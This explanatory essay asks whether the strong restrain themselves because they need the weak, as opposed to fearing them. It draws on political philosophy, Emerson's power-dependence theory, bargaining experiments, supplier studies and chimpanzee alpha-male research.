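# Whether needing others restrains the powerful: mutual dependence as a substitute for equal power

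## How does restraint by need differ from restraint by fear?

When one party is much stronger than another, it often takes less than it could. Writers on power have offered two self-interested reasons. Under restraint by fear, the strong party may hold back because the weaker one could hurt it in return. Under restraint by need, it may hold back because the weaker one supplies help it wants and would stop if mistreated. (Affection, habit and conscience also lead people to treat each other well, but they can do so whatever the distribution of power.) The difference matters to subjects under a ruler and to workers under an employer, and it has lately come up in arguments about AI systems that still rely on human labour and infrastructure. If only fear restrains the strong, the weak are safe only while they can fight back, but if need does too, people who could not win a fight may still have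 leverage, the ability to change another party's conduct by withholding something it needs or by harming it.

### The case for rough equality

The better-known view is that restraint requires rough equality of power. Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), began from the claim that people are roughly equal because, even if one man is visibly stronger than another, "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", by a secret plot or by joining with others in the same danger. On its own, this equality leads to conflict. Everyone has the same hope of getting what they want, so people who want the same thing become enemies, and each has reason to strike first and to go on mastering others until nobody left can endanger him. But equality also means that no one, however strong or wise, can count on living out his natural span, so each has a reason to give up his claim to everything if the rest will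 do the same. The argument depends on the strong being vulnerable, since a man whom nobody could kill would lack that reason to make peace.

A century later Hume, in *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*, made the point by imagining rational creatures living among us who are so much weaker in body and mind that they could never resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thought that humanity would require us to treat them gently, but that we would owe them no justice and they could hold no property against us. Society "supposes a degree of equality", and here there would only be command on one side and obedience on the other. He thought animals were actually in this position. He added that Europeans had been tempted to imagine themselves equally far above the Indians, and had thrown off all restraint in how they treated them.

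Two paragraphs later, however, Hume added a second condition for justice, that people need one another. If each person had within himself everything he needed to survive and reproduce, he argued, there would be no justice, because forbearance would serve no purpose and each would prefer himself to everyone else as far as his power allowed. He then described justice spreading from families to societies, and then to societies that trade with one another, as the connections between people grew. He seems to have thought that justice needs both rough equality and mutual need. His aside about women is hard to reconcile with the first condition. He wrote that men acting together have enough force in every country to keep women in slavery, yet women commonly break up the male alliance through charm and social skill and obtain a share of its rights. In his account, they do this without threatening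 the men.

Anthropologists also make a version of the equality claim. In *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy*, Boehm (1993) argued from a cross-cultural survey that egalitarian societies stay that way because followers deliberately dominate their leaders. Elsewhere Boehm described a coalition of the whole community that watches for bullies and is prepared to use force against them, even to kill them. Members of such a band may differ considerably in strength, but none is stronger than all the others combined. The coalition is a permanent form of Hobbes's "confederacy". Great apes also sometimes form coalitions against a dominant animal, but these tend to be small and short-lived, according to *Dynamics of Alliance Formation and the Egalitarian Revolution* (2008), which models alliance formation mathematically.

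Researchers disagree about how typical such bands were. *Human prestige psychology can promote adaptive inequality in social influence* (2026) cites foraging populations that were not strictly equal, including peoples of the Pacific Northwest coast, where archaeologists have found signs of slavery. That evidence bears more on how common egalitarian bands were than on how they controlled their leaders. Some of the controls that Boehm catalogued were nonviolent, such as disobedience, which deprives a would-be chief of his followers' help.

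### Power on loan

The rival idea, that need restrains rulers, is older than Hobbes. The French jurist La Boétie wrote *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude* as a student around 1550. In it he asked why a million people obey one man who is often weaker and more cowardly than they are. He observed that a tyrant has only two eyes, two hands and one body. The other eyes that spy for him, and the feet that trample cities on his orders, belong to the people he rules. They therefore don't need to fight him, because they can stop working for him. "Resolve to serve no more, and you are at once freed", La Boétie told them, and the tyrant will fall like a colossus whose pedestal someone has pulled away.

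The "you" in that sentence is a whole people. One peasant who stops serving barely weakens the tyrant and will probably suffer for it. In the first part of the essay, La Boétie wrote as if people only had to wish for freedom to have it, but in the third part he better explained why the wish so rarely succeeds. Five or six men influence the tyrant and share his plunder. Six hundred profit under those six, and the six hundred maintain six thousand more, who govern provinces and handle money, and so on until millions are tied to the tyrant. The ruler does need his subjects, but he rules them through helpers, whom he pays out of what they take from everyone else.

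Hume made the same distinction in *Of the First Principles of Government*. He argued that force is always on the side of the governed, so rulers have nothing to support them but opinion, by which he meant people's belief that the government serves their interest or has a right to rule. A sultan of Egypt might drive his harmless subjects like beasts, but he had to lead his mamluks, the slave soldiers who formed his army, like men. Fear is secondary in this account because a tyrant who ruled by fear alone could threaten people only with his own bodily strength. Some people must obey him for another reason before others have grounds to fear him. The sultan's need for his soldiers protects them, but it does little for a peasant whose crops they can seize.

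La Boétie doubted that being needed reliably protected even a ruler's closest advisers. Seneca and Burrus managed the emperor Nero's affairs and had his affection, yet La Boétie says that both died cruelly and that less scrupulous favourites fared no better. One possible reply is that Nero needed advisers, but not those two in particular, because other men were waiting to replace them.

### Emerson's theory of dependence

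That reply depends on some measure of how much one party needs another, and the sociologist Richard Emerson devised one. In *Power-Dependence Relations*, Emerson (1962) objected to calling people powerful or weak without saying over whom. Someone who dominates one neighbour may defer to the next, so power is a property of the relation between two actors, each a person or a group.

In Emerson's account, A's dependence on B, written D_ab, rises with how much A wants the things B can help him get and falls with how easily A can get them elsewhere. The drawbacks of the alternatives also matter. A second job offer makes an employee less dependent on her present employer, but not by much if the new job means a long commute. Emerson left exactly how the two variables combine to experiment, but A must both want what B can help him get and have trouble getting it elsewhere. Nero could badly want good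 advice and still not depend on any particular adviser if he could easily find another.

Power came next. The power of A over B, or P_ab, is the amount of resistance on B's part that A could overcome. It is a potential, and it becomes visible only when A demands something that B would rather refuse. The theory then consists of two equations:

P_ab = D_ba

P_ba = D_ab

A's power over B equals B's dependence on A, and B's power over A equals A's dependence on B. A lender has power over a house builder who needs a loan and knows of no other lender. If a second lender opens across the street, the first loses power over the builder without becoming any poorer.

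Every relation thus contains two dependences. Emerson called the difference between the two sides' power the power advantage, or power imbalance. He called the average of their dependences cohesion, for which mutual dependence is a plainer name. He insisted that equal powers do not cancel out. Two casual friends may be evenly balanced, and so may a pair like Leopold and Loeb, the Chicago students who committed a murder together in 1924, but the second pair have a far stronger hold on each other.

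Some invented numbers show why it helps to keep the two quantities apart. In both of these pairs A is the stronger party.

| | A's dependence on B | B's dependence on A | Power imbalance | Mutual dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Second pair | 8 | 10 | 2 | 9 |

A's advantage over B is the same in both pairs. But B's power over A is 2 in the first pair and 8 in the second, so B could overcome four times as much resistance from A in the second. Formally, the claim that need can substitute for equal power rests on the fact that a weak party's power over a strong one comes from the strong party's dependence, which can be high even when the weak party is more dependent still.

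The example does not show that B gets better treatment in the second pair. A's power over B has also grown, from 4 to 10, so A can push B further than before, and the equations don't determine which effect is stronger. Experimenters have since tested this with people in bargaining games. The two imbalances are also equal only because Emerson measured them by subtraction. Measured by ratio, B is twice as dependent as A in the first pair but only a quarter more dependent in the second, which makes the second pair more equal.

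Emerson thought that lopsided relations were unstable, because the stronger party tends to use its advantage and the weaker one then reacts. Sometimes the weaker party merely adjusts its values so that the demands hurt less. Emerson called this cost reduction, and it need not change the imbalance at all. Four other reactions do change it, and he called them balancing operations. With A as the stronger party:

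1. B comes to want less of what A provides.
2. B finds other sources for it.
3. A comes to want more of what B provides. Emerson's usual case was status: a group gives its most valued members prestige, which costs little to give, and so acquires a hold on people who could easily leave.
4. A loses his alternatives, typically because the people who could replace one another join together and deal with him as one. Emerson's historical example was organised labour.

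All four operations move the relation towards balance, but they leave B in different positions. In the first pair in the table, A's dependence is 2 and B's is 4. If B loses interest or finds another supplier, B's dependence drops to 2, which balances the relation but leaves B's power over A at 2. If instead B joins a coalition, or A comes to value B more, A's dependence rises to 4 and B's power over A doubles. The first two operations reduce A's power over B, but only the last two give A more reason to hold back out of need. Joining a coalition is also the answer to La Boétie's problem with the word "you", since a ruler who could ignore any one subject may be unable to do without all of them.

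A strong party can reduce its dependence on weaker ones by finding substitutes or breaking up the coalition. Sometimes its dependence falls without any effort on its part. In a thought experiment, Emerson imagined two children who have only each other to play with and who settle into taking turns. Then a third child moves into the neighbourhood and makes friends with A but not with B. B is as strong as before and just as good a playmate, yet Emerson predicted that A would slowly come to dominate. His evidence was two laboratory studies, which he summarised in a few lines without figures. One found that people conform less to a group when other groups accept them, which at least supports the half of his definition that concerns alternatives.

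### Telling the two apart

Emerson's concept of dependence is too broad to separate need from fear. In a footnote he remarked that it covers most if not all of the forms of power listed by the psychologists John French and Bertram Raven, and their list includes coercion. On that reading, fear becomes a kind of need, and a shopkeeper "depends" on the local gangster not to break the shop's windows.

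Ordinary usage is narrower. After reviewing several centuries of it, the political scientist David Baldwin (1980) distinguished two senses of dependence in *Interdependence and power*. In one, a party is dependent if outside events affect it. In the other, it relies on someone else to meet a need and would be worse off without them. The second is the usual sense in world affairs, and Baldwin found it as far back as a seventeenth-century remark about depending on foreign countries for hemp. He also cited the economist Albert Hirschman, who held that a country's influence over a trading partner depends on how much the partner gains from the trade, which is close to Emerson's equation applied to nations.

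What separates the shopkeeper from the buyer of hemp is how each would fare if the other party simply vanished. The shopkeeper would be delighted. The buyer would be short of rope. A little algebra makes this usable. Let R be what the strong party gets from the relation while it lasts. Let O be what it would get if the weak party just left; this is its outside option, what it can obtain alone or from someone else. And let H be the damage the weak party could do on top of leaving. If relations break down completely, the strong party ends up with O − H, its disagreement point. So by mistreating the weak party it risks losing

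(R − O) + H

where the bracket measures need and H measures fear.

Fear and need give the strong party opposite wishes. If it fears someone it does not need, it would like that person disarmed or dead, and Hobbes expected frightened men to attempt exactly this. If it needs someone, it wants that person alive and working nearby, but not necessarily free. An owner with irreplaceable workers might lock the gates. Hume's weak creatures have the same problem. He wrote that they would immediately have to hand over whatever we coveted. Their usefulness would therefore gain them nothing. Being needed gives the weak party leverage only where it can withhold its help.

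Sorting weak parties by what they can give and what they can do in return shows where the two explanations part company:

| | Can harm the strong party | Cannot harm it |
|---|---|---|
| **Supplies help it wants** | Need and fear both favour restraint | Only need favours restraint |
| **Supplies nothing it wants** | Only fear favours restraint | Neither favours restraint |

The dispute is mostly about the top right-hand cell. Hume's creatures belong there if they have anything we want, and he expected them to get kindness at best. La Boétie's subjects belong there too, but he expected them to bring down tyrants just by ceasing to serve.

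Observers can seldom see motives, so a claim that need is at work has to rest on patterns of conduct. Three tests are useful.

Restraint by need depends on the strong party's alternatives, while restraint by fear depends on the weak party's capacity to harm. Imagine two employers whose workers are equally unable to hurt them, one in a town full of job-seekers and the other in a town with none. If need restrains employers, the second should be more lenient. If fear restrains them, the supply of labour should make no difference, but arming the workers should make a large one.

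**Is restraint shown only to the useful?** Hume's sultan led the soldiers he needed and drove everyone else, but fear would produce the same contrast, because the soldiers were also the men with weapons. A better test is whether, among harmless people, the strong party is gentler to those who supply something than to those who supply nothing. If it is equally gentle to both, its motive is probably kindness or some general rule.

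**Does restraint end when a substitute appears?** In Emerson's example of the playmates, B is as strong after the new child arrives as before, so a change in A's behaviour is hard to attribute to fear, unless the newcomer would also take A's side in a fight. This test takes time, because Emerson expected domination to set in slowly, and a habit such as taking turns may continue for a while after the need that produced it has gone. If good treatment goes on long after the strong party could have replaced the weak one, something besides need is sustaining it.

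Real cases are often hard to classify even with these tests, because help and harm tend to come from the same people. Suppose a leader has five supporters and his rival has four. If one supporter goes home, the sides are level at four each. If he joins the rival instead, the leader is behind by four to five. The margin has then shifted by two, half from the loss of the man's help and half from the new threat he poses. A leader who tries to keep this man happy is therefore acting equally from need and fear. An alpha male chimpanzee who relies on an ally to keep his rank is in much the same position. So were the Roman emperors, because the access that made their favourites useful also put them close enough to kill. La Boétie observed that most earlier tyrants, including Domitian and Commodus, were killed by their closest favourites.

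In that example, need and fear occur together because the supporter could join a rival. Without a rival, a disappointed supporter can only withdraw his help, so any consideration the leader still shows him cannot come from fear of his changing sides. The clearest evidence on need should therefore come from settings where the weak can leave or refuse but cannot join an enemy of the strong or strike back themselves.

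## Do experiments show that mutual dependence restrains people?

Laboratory bargaining comes close to such a setting. Two people negotiate, neither has a rival camp to join, and the experimenter decides what each could get elsewhere and whether they can hurt each other. Lawler's *Power Processes in Bargaining* (1992) reviews a series of these experiments, many of which he developed with Samuel Bacharach, a specialist in industrial relations. Lawler and Bacharach started from Emerson's theory but paid more attention to mutual dependence than he had.

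### Bargaining when neither side has a good alternative

Each subject represented an imaginary group in conflict with another group. The two representatives traded offers over several rounds on an issue where more for one side meant less for the other. Neither knew how much the other would earn from a given settlement. The experimenters told subjects to do as well as they could for their own group without regard to the other, so generosity is unlikely to explain the results.

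The experimenters varied dependence by changing the deal each subject could expect from an alternative bargaining partner. A subject with a good alternative would lose little by breaking off the talks. In some experiments, subjects could also destroy part of the opponent's resources in each round, up to a limit that might be 10 per cent in one condition and 90 per cent in another.

Lawler called the loss from breaking off (R − O) an opportunity cost and any further damage from the opponent (H) a retaliation cost. In the experiments without punishment, H was zero, so nobody conceded out of fear of attack.

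Subjects conceded more when both had poor alternatives than when both had good ones, and they settled far more often. When both had poor alternatives, more than half of the pairs usually reached agreement (for example, 75 and 63 per cent), compared with figures such as 13 and 19 per cent when both had good ones. If conceding counts as restraint, this is fairly direct evidence that needing each other can restrain people who cannot hurt each other.

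Lawler described the result in terms of total power, which is twice mutual dependence, and relative power, which compares one party's power with the other's. He proposed that when the parties have equal power, more total power leads to more conciliation and less hostility.

The finding covers only half of what Emerson meant by dependence, which also included how much a party wants what the other supplies. Early experiments in the series varied this too, by changing the most money that subjects could win, and the results went against the theory. Subjects with more at stake worked harder to overcome the power this gave their opponent, for instance by conceding less, whereas people who lacked alternatives gave way. This makes it harder to predict how the powerful will behave, since a ruler or employer who needs someone's help may both lack alternatives and want the help badly.

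Bacharach and Lawler (1981), in *Power and Tactics in Bargaining*, examined whose dependence people consider when they choose tactics. They described a dispute over a pay rise and varied how good the employee's and the employer's alternatives were and how much each cared about the outcome. Respondents estimated how likely each side was to argue its own merits, form a coalition, threaten to leave or avoid the conflict. They based these estimates mainly on how much that side depended on the other, and much less on how much the other depended on it. This is consistent with the idea that needing others restrains people, but the dispute was hypothetical, and people who hold a real advantage may behave differently from what people predict.

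### The power to punish

Subjects also did damage less often when both could do a great deal of it than when both could do only a little. Lawler's explanation was that each subject feared retaliation more and, because the other did too, expected an attack less. In one of the two studies, the effect appeared mainly in the later stages of bargaining, after subjects had felt the consequences of using their power.

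When one subject could do more damage than the other, both inflicted damage more often, and at about the same rate. The stronger subject had less retaliation to fear. Lawler argued that the weaker one expected an attack and wanted to show that it would resist. He limited this claim to weaker parties who could still do significant harm. He also cautioned against applying the theory to arms races, because it assumes that punishments are mild enough for people to use them repeatedly.

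*Does Aggression Deter or Invite Reciprocal Behavior* describes the experimental evidence on whether mutual threats keep the peace as divided. Lawler himself acknowledged a classic trucking game from 1962, in which Deutsch and Krauss found that people who had the power to punish tended to use it, and that each punishment provoked another. In *Social motives and trust in integrative negotiation*, De Dreu, Giebels and Van De Vliert (1998) found that when cooperative negotiators had a high capacity to punish, they trusted each other less, exchanged less information and reached agreements with less combined value. Individualistic negotiators did not change, presumably because they trusted little to begin with. The samples were small, at 41 and 21. Still, a negotiator who merely lacks alternatives threatens nobody, so need may produce restraint without this loss of trust.

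The sociologist Linda Molm spent ten years studying relations in which people could both reward and punish each other. In *The early research*, Molm (2010) described the project's first five experiments, which compared reward power with punishment power in equivalent structures. Subjects gave or withheld benefits without negotiating, then waited to see what came back. Emerson had assumed that people with an advantage would use it, and those with an advantage in reward power did. But in *The structural determination of power use*, another chapter of the same book, Molm (1997) reported that people in every position rarely punished, so punishment power had weak effects.

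Her explanation is that people can use reward power without meaning to, but punishment has to be deliberate. Suppose A can exchange with either B or C, but not both at once. Whenever A turns to C, B goes without and has to offer more to win A back, though A may have no wish to exploit B and may not be thinking about B at all. To punish B, A has to decide to hurt B and do it at a moment when B will take it as a penalty for failing to reward A. When Molm created conditions in which having an advantage in either kind of power did prompt people to use it, reward power and punishment power had equivalent effects.

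This would explain clumsy punishment, but not why people hardly punished at all, even when they had a strong incentive. Molm (1997), in *Dependence and risk*, attributed their restraint to risk and the fear of loss. A punished partner may stop giving or may retaliate, so "loss" could reflect need for what the partner gives, fear of retaliation, or both. People coerced more once they ran no risk of retaliation, which suggests that fear of it was at least part of the reason.

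Molm (2010), in *A theory of coercion in social exchange*, restricted her theory to settings where people can neither change the structure nor avoid a partner's rewards and punishments, so punishing someone did not risk driving them away. Where people can leave, their alternatives limit how hard anyone can punish them. Lawler took this reasoning from Emerson. If B gets benefits worth 30 from A and could get 20 from someone else, A can make B worse off by up to 10. Beyond that, B does better by leaving, and A loses both B's help and its power over B.

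Molm's results on rewards are less encouraging, because a strong party that never punishes anyone can still reduce a weak partner's share by spending its time on other people. In *The value of exchange*, Molm found that a person's power over a partner grew with the value of what that person could get from others, and that this mattered about as much as how available the others were. We would expect this if need restrains the strong, since they took more from a partner as they needed that partner less.

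### Need between unequal parties

The agreement rates of 75 and 13 per cent come from pairs of equals. They show that dependence makes equals more accommodating, but not whether it can restrain the stronger party when power is unequal.

Some arithmetic helps show the difference between the two claims. Suppose A and B have 100 points to divide, and each has an outside option. If they agree, each first takes the value of its outside option, and they split the rest equally. Bargaining theorists often assume something like this, though real people may not behave this way.

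| | A's outside option | B's outside option | Left to split | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Equal, both alternatives poor** | 20 | 20 | 60 | 50 | 50 |
| **Equal, both alternatives good** | 45 | 45 | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| **Unequal, high mutual dependence** | 40 | 0 | 60 | 70 | 30 |
| **Unequal, low mutual dependence** | 60 | 20 | 20 | 70 | 30 |

The amount left to split is what the two would lose in total if they failed to agree. It rises with mutual dependence, so people who need each other more have a stronger reason to reach a deal. But B gets 30 in both unequal cases, because B's share depends only on the gap between the outside options. Emerson's equations left open whether a weak party gains when both sides become more dependent by the same amount. On these assumptions, B is more likely to get a deal, but the terms are no better because the two increases cancel out.

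Lawler's measures cannot test this because they describe pairs, not each party separately. He averaged the two parties' concessions, so a pair in which the weaker side gave up a lot and the stronger side gave up nothing could score the same as a pair in which both sides conceded equally.

One experiment in the series varied both people's dependence on each other and their ability to punish each other. Earlier work had found that equals reached agreement more often than unequals. In this later study, they did so only if they were equal in both respects and their mutual dependence was high. If need could substitute for equality, equality should matter least where people need each other most, which is the opposite of this result. Another possible explanation is that few pairs agree when both sides have good alternatives, so inequality has little room to lower the rate further.

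A failed negotiation between unequals is also not always bad for the weaker side. Lawler expected the stronger party to hold out for terms that reflected its advantage, and the weaker party to deny that the advantage should count. Explicit bargaining requires both to consent, which gives the weaker party a ready argument for equal treatment. In some of the negotiations that failed, the weaker side may have been right to refuse what it was offered.

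An experiment with business students separated imbalance from mutual dependence more clearly. The students negotiated face to face in pairs, and either neither, one or both members could break off and start again with someone else. Pairs in which only one could leave haggled more over shares, looked less for trades that would help both, and ended up with less in total. Pairs in which both could leave depended on each other least, yet they did about as well as pairs in which neither could, so the worse results seem to have come from the imbalance.

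This is hard to reconcile with Lawler's finding that pairs with good alternatives seldom settled, but the tasks differed. Lawler's subjects had some idea of the deal they would get elsewhere, whereas the students had only the possibility of new talks. The students could also increase the total, while Lawler's subjects were dividing a fixed amount.

One-sided exit did harm only among students told to maximise their own outcomes. Students told to consider both sides' outcomes did no worse for the imbalance, so their motives protected the weaker person where need had not. In *The Alternative Negotiator as the Invisible Third at the Table*, Giebels, de Dreu and van de Vliert (1998) also gave one person the option of turning to someone else, and varied how strong and dominant that other negotiator seemed. Individualistic negotiators did less joint problem-solving when the alternative seemed weak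 and submissive than when he or she seemed strong and dominant. A submissive alternative makes leaving more attractive, so the result fits restraint by need, but it also means that the strong make less effort as soon as they think someone else would be easier to deal with.

### Firms that need each other

In a laboratory the experimenter fixes everyone's alternatives, but elsewhere people try to change them. Lawler expected parties to keep seeking an advantage even after their power became equal, because each would anticipate further conflicts. If both find other partners, mutual dependence falls and their later disputes become harder to settle. Mutual dependence and the pressure to settle both increase if the parties instead make themselves harder to replace. Companies can also buy the firm they depend on.

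Casciaro and Piskorski (2005) studied mergers and acquisitions across industries among US public companies between 1985 and 2000. Mutual dependence was a key driver of these deals, while power imbalance was an obstacle to them. These opposite effects are a good reason to treat the two separately, as Emerson did. Their implications for restraint are less clear. Owners who sell a company normally get paid for it, so a merger is a kind of accommodation. But the buyer also gains control of something the other firm could have withheld, so it no longer has to keep that firm willing to provide it. A plausible reason that imbalance hinders mergers is that the stronger company already gets favourable terms and sees little point in paying for control, however much the weaker one would like to merge.

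A study of the car industry looked at firms that stayed separate. Buyers at Ford and Chrysler reported on 151 relationships with outside suppliers, comparing each supplier with the best alternative on matters such as price, quality and flexibility. The more the two sides depended on each other in total, the better the relationship performed for the carmaker, even after allowing for imbalance. Firms that depended more on each other also cooperated more on design and costs and exchanged more accurate and timely information, but they did not trust each other noticeably more. Good performance also made the firms more dependent on each other, but the positive effect of dependence remained after allowing for this.

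Carmakers did worse with suppliers that needed them more than they needed the suppliers. They readily pressed their advantage, and probably did worse because they lost more in cooperation than they gained on price. Where the carmaker was the more dependent side, its results were neither better nor worse, apparently because small suppliers seldom dared to press an advantage over a much larger company.

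These ratings came from the buyers, so they measure how the carmaker fared and provide little direct evidence of how suppliers did. But they count against the idea that need automatically restrains the strong. The carmakers seem to have lost money by squeezing dependent suppliers, and they did it anyway. One manager recalled that his company used to like having a supplier totally dependent on it, but no longer did.

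## Do alpha males hold back because they need allies?

A dominant male chimpanzee faces a choice similar to that of a carmaker deciding how hard to squeeze a supplier. The alpha, or highest-ranking male in a group, can usually beat any other male one against one, and he takes precedence with females who are ready to mate. But two males together can often beat him. If he needs one of them as an ally, he has a reason to let that male have something he could otherwise keep. Primates are useful for studying restraint because no law or contract protects the weak, and because observers can count most of what the animals want from each other, such as food, matings, grooming and help in fights.

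### Kingmakers

The best-known case is the chimpanzee colony at Burgers' Zoo in Arnhem, the Netherlands, which the primatologist Frans de Waal described in *Chimpanzee Politics* (1982). Three adult males, Yeroen, Luit and Nikkie, competed for the top rank. Yeroen held it until 1976, when Luit displaced him. Nikkie, the youngest, helped Luit by keeping away the females who supported Yeroen. Yeroen then teamed up with Nikkie, and they brought Luit down the following year. Nikkie became alpha, but he could not control Luit without Yeroen.

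Yeroen could have backed Luit instead. De Waal argues that Luit was strong enough to lead alone and would have owed Yeroen little, whereas Nikkie could not lead without him. In Emerson's terms, Yeroen chose the partner who would depend on him more. In return for his support, he got access to females and regained some of the standing he had lost. In 1980 Nikkie and Yeroen fell out, apparently over females, and Nikkie lost his rank to Luit almost at once.

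Something similar happened in the wild. One group in the Mahale Mountains of Tanzania had 27 members but only three adult males. The third-ranking male, the weakest of the three, decided which of the other two led. He supported the alpha at first, then changed sides. With his backing, the second-ranking male attacked the alpha and took his place, and the old alpha lost his exclusive mating rights.

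In *Social bonds provide multiple pathways to reproductive success in wild male chimpanzees*, Feldblum, Krupenye and colleagues (2021) cited earlier research on one captive and one wild group in which such kingmakers, the potential allies of two higher-ranking rivals, temporarily mated more than their rank would suggest. Emerson's theory would predict this, because a kingmaker has leverage while the other two are rivals and neither can win alone. He loses it if one of them dies or becomes strong enough to do without help.

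An alpha can also exploit other males' rivalry. In a different Mahale group, an alpha called Kalunde had two strong males below him, Shike and Nsaba. He only had to side with one to stop the other from challenging him, so he did not depend heavily on either. But his position rested on having both to play off against each other. After Shike fell fatally ill in December 1991, a former alpha, Ntologi, regained the top rank.

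In all these cases, alphas both need their allies and fear them, since an ally who can leave can also join the other side. The cases are also stories about a few individuals, and observers may remember the dramatic stories best. Researchers therefore used mating records to find out whether alphas generally give something up for support.

### Why alphas don't father all the young

An alpha chimpanzee rarely keeps all the matings for himself. In Feldblum and colleagues' sample from Gombe National Park in Tanzania, alphas fathered about 20 per cent of the infants, more than males of any other rank.

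Biologists offer two main explanations for why other males get to mate. In the concession model, the alpha could keep them away but lets some of them mate in exchange for favours such as support in fights. In incomplete control models, he cannot keep them away. These models build on the idea of priority of access, which *Comparable Overall Copulation Rates Yet Rank‐Biased Access to Likely Fertile Females* explains in a discussion of bonobos. Males effectively queue by rank. If only one female is receptive, the top male can guard her and exclude the rest. If three are receptive at once, he can't guard them all, and the males behind him get a chance. Guarding even one female also becomes more demanding as the number of rivals grows.

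Only the concession model involves restraint. An alpha who is simply outnumbered may look tolerant while taking everything he can get.

| | Incomplete control | Concessions |
|---|---|---|
| **Why do other males mate?** | The alpha cannot stop them | The alpha lets some of them |
| **Which of them should mate most?** | Those of high rank | Those who groom or support the alpha |
| **When should the alpha's share fall?** | When there are many rivals or several receptive females | When he needs more support |

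In *Male chimpanzees exchange political support for mating opportunities*, Duffy, Wrangham and Silk (2007) studied whether an alpha male made concessions to his allies in the Kanyawara community of Kibale National Park, Uganda. For 22 months, they recorded which males supported him and whose matings he disrupted. His frequent supporters mated more often than expected for their rank, and he interfered least with the males who supported him most. This is close to a direct observation of restraint, because it concerns what the alpha did when he could have interfered. But the study covered only one alpha, and his supporters may have differed from other males in ways unrelated to their support.

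Bray, Pusey and Gilby (2016) ran a larger test in *Incomplete control and concessions explain mating skew in male chimpanzees*, using 36 years of Gombe records that covered eight alphas and several thousand matings. They found the most support for incomplete control. The alpha was less likely to be the one mating when a party had more males and more receptive females. Among the other males, high rank became a greater advantage as the number of males rose, as we would expect if they were competing for the females the alpha could not guard.

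But they also found evidence that alphas make concessions. Male chimpanzees maintain friendly relations mainly by grooming, or picking through each other's fur. The more time a male spent grooming with the alpha, the more likely he was to mate while the alpha was present. An alpha can interfere most easily when he is nearby, so this pattern suggests that he was tolerating mating by his grooming partners.

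The grooming result also bears on whether alphas hold back out of need or fear. A male who stops grooming the alpha deprives him of a service without hurting him, so if alphas tolerated matings in return for grooming alone, need would be the only explanation. But Bray and colleagues mostly treated grooming as a sign of a wider bond, which includes help in fights. At Ngogo, another Ugandan site, Watts (2002) found that males reciprocated both grooming and support, and also exchanged one for the other. A male who grooms the alpha may therefore also be one the alpha has reason to fear as an opponent.

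A second difficulty is that an alpha can let other males mate and still lose few offspring to them, if he tolerates them when a female is unlikely to conceive and guards her when she is fertile. At Wamba, in the Democratic Republic of Congo, for example, male bonobos mated at similar rates overall, but high-ranking males had better access to females who were probably fertile.

Feldblum and colleagues dealt with this problem by using genetic tests to identify the fathers of infants at Gombe. They had 56 conceptions with known fathers, and in 45 of these the father was not the alpha at the time. For each conception, they tested whether the eligible males' social relationships in the previous year helped to predict which of them was the father. They allowed for age, rank and how closely each male was related to the mother.

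Among subordinates, a male whose bond with the alpha was one standard deviation stronger had about 44 per cent higher odds of being the father, though the estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range from 3 to 102 per cent. Bonds with the second-ranking male brought no such advantage. This favours the idea that alphas had something particular to give, because we would expect both kinds of bond to help if the successful males had just been good at getting on with powerful companions.

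Males with many close associates also fathered more young, whether or not those associates included the alpha. Having many close associates predicted fatherhood better than the bond with the alpha, which by itself improved the researchers' predictions only slightly. Males with many close associates also tended to form coalitions with males who were not allied with each other. According to PsyPost's *Male chimpanzees choose their allies carefully*, earlier research at Gombe had found that males who did this were the only non-alphas to father offspring. They may benefit because several rivals want their help, because nobody wants to fight a male with so many friends, or because their friends help them guard females. Feldblum and colleagues could not say which.

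The study was also observational, so healthier or more capable males might make more friends and father more infants without either causing the other. Feldblum and colleagues thought this less likely because the two kinds of relationship predicted fatherhood independently, but a healthy male might form both kinds easily.

Feldblum and colleagues' results conflict with Bray and colleagues' on one point. In Bray's mating records, rank mattered among the males below the alpha. In Feldblum's paternity data, it had little direct effect once friendships were taken into account, and males ranked second to tenth each fathered roughly 7 to 10 per cent of the young. Feldblum and colleagues suggested that their smaller sample might explain the difference, or that subordinates were mating at the wrong time. Concessions alone are unlikely to explain such similar shares, because the tenth-ranking male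 is probably little help in a fight, and an alpha would have little reason to let him father nearly as many young as the second. It seems more likely that he mated when the alpha wasn't looking. Wroblewski, Murray and colleagues, also working at Gombe, listed furtive matings, coalitions and female preferences among the things that weaken the link between rank and fatherhood.

The two models can also apply together. Ngogo had more males than any chimpanzee community previously studied, so guarding a female alone should have been nearly impossible. Some top-ranking males responded by guarding females in pairs or trios, driving off other males and tolerating each other's matings. In this situation, an alpha needs allies because he can't control mating alone, and he shares matings with them because he would otherwise lose more to other males.

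### Where alphas need fewer allies

If alphas groom other males to win their support, alphas who need less support should groom less. *Alpha male chimpanzee grooming patterns* (Foster, Gilby and colleagues, 2009) compared three successive alphas at Gombe. Frodo, the largest at about 51 kilograms, groomed other males least, and Wilkie, the smallest at about 37, spent the most time grooming them. Freud's weight was in between. The researchers suggested that a small male has to win other males' support because he can't intimidate them as a big male can. The males' aggression fitted the same pattern.

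Three males are too few to establish a general pattern, and two other findings from the same study make it less convincing that alphas groom others because they need allies. First, each male groomed at much the same rate before, during and after his time as alpha. If Wilkie groomed others to keep their support as alpha, he should have groomed more once he had a rank to defend. As a small male, he may have needed allies throughout his life, but he may also just have been sociable. Second, all three tended to groom high-, middle- and low-ranking males equally, although high-ranking males should be more useful allies.

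Grooming others also differs from letting them mate. Gilby, who worked on both studies, said in *Chimpanzee males court friends in high places* (2016) that he wanted to test whether alphas vary in how much they concede. He expected large males firmly in control to gain little from conceding. Smaller alphas might offer favours to subordinates "to placate them or earn their support in fights". An alpha with a weak hold on his rank has reason to do both, because he fears his subordinates and needs their help.

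Researchers found that bonobo alphas father a larger share of the young than chimpanzee alphas. They had expected a smaller share, based on the incomplete control account, because bonobo females become receptive again unusually soon after giving birth, so more of them tend to be available at the same time. *Paternity and kin structure among neighbouring groups in wild bonobos at Wamba* reports that alphas in two groups fathered nine of eleven offspring. At another site, LuiKotale, the most successful male fathered 62 per cent.

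Bonobo males seldom form coalitions with each other, so a bonobo alpha has less male support to reward. The concession model therefore predicts his higher share of offspring. Other differences could also explain it. For instance, bonobo mothers help their adult sons compete, and an alpha with a powerful mother may be better at keeping rivals away. The sample of eleven offspring is also small. Still, researchers who relied on the incomplete control account made the wrong prediction.

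### Monkeys that supply food

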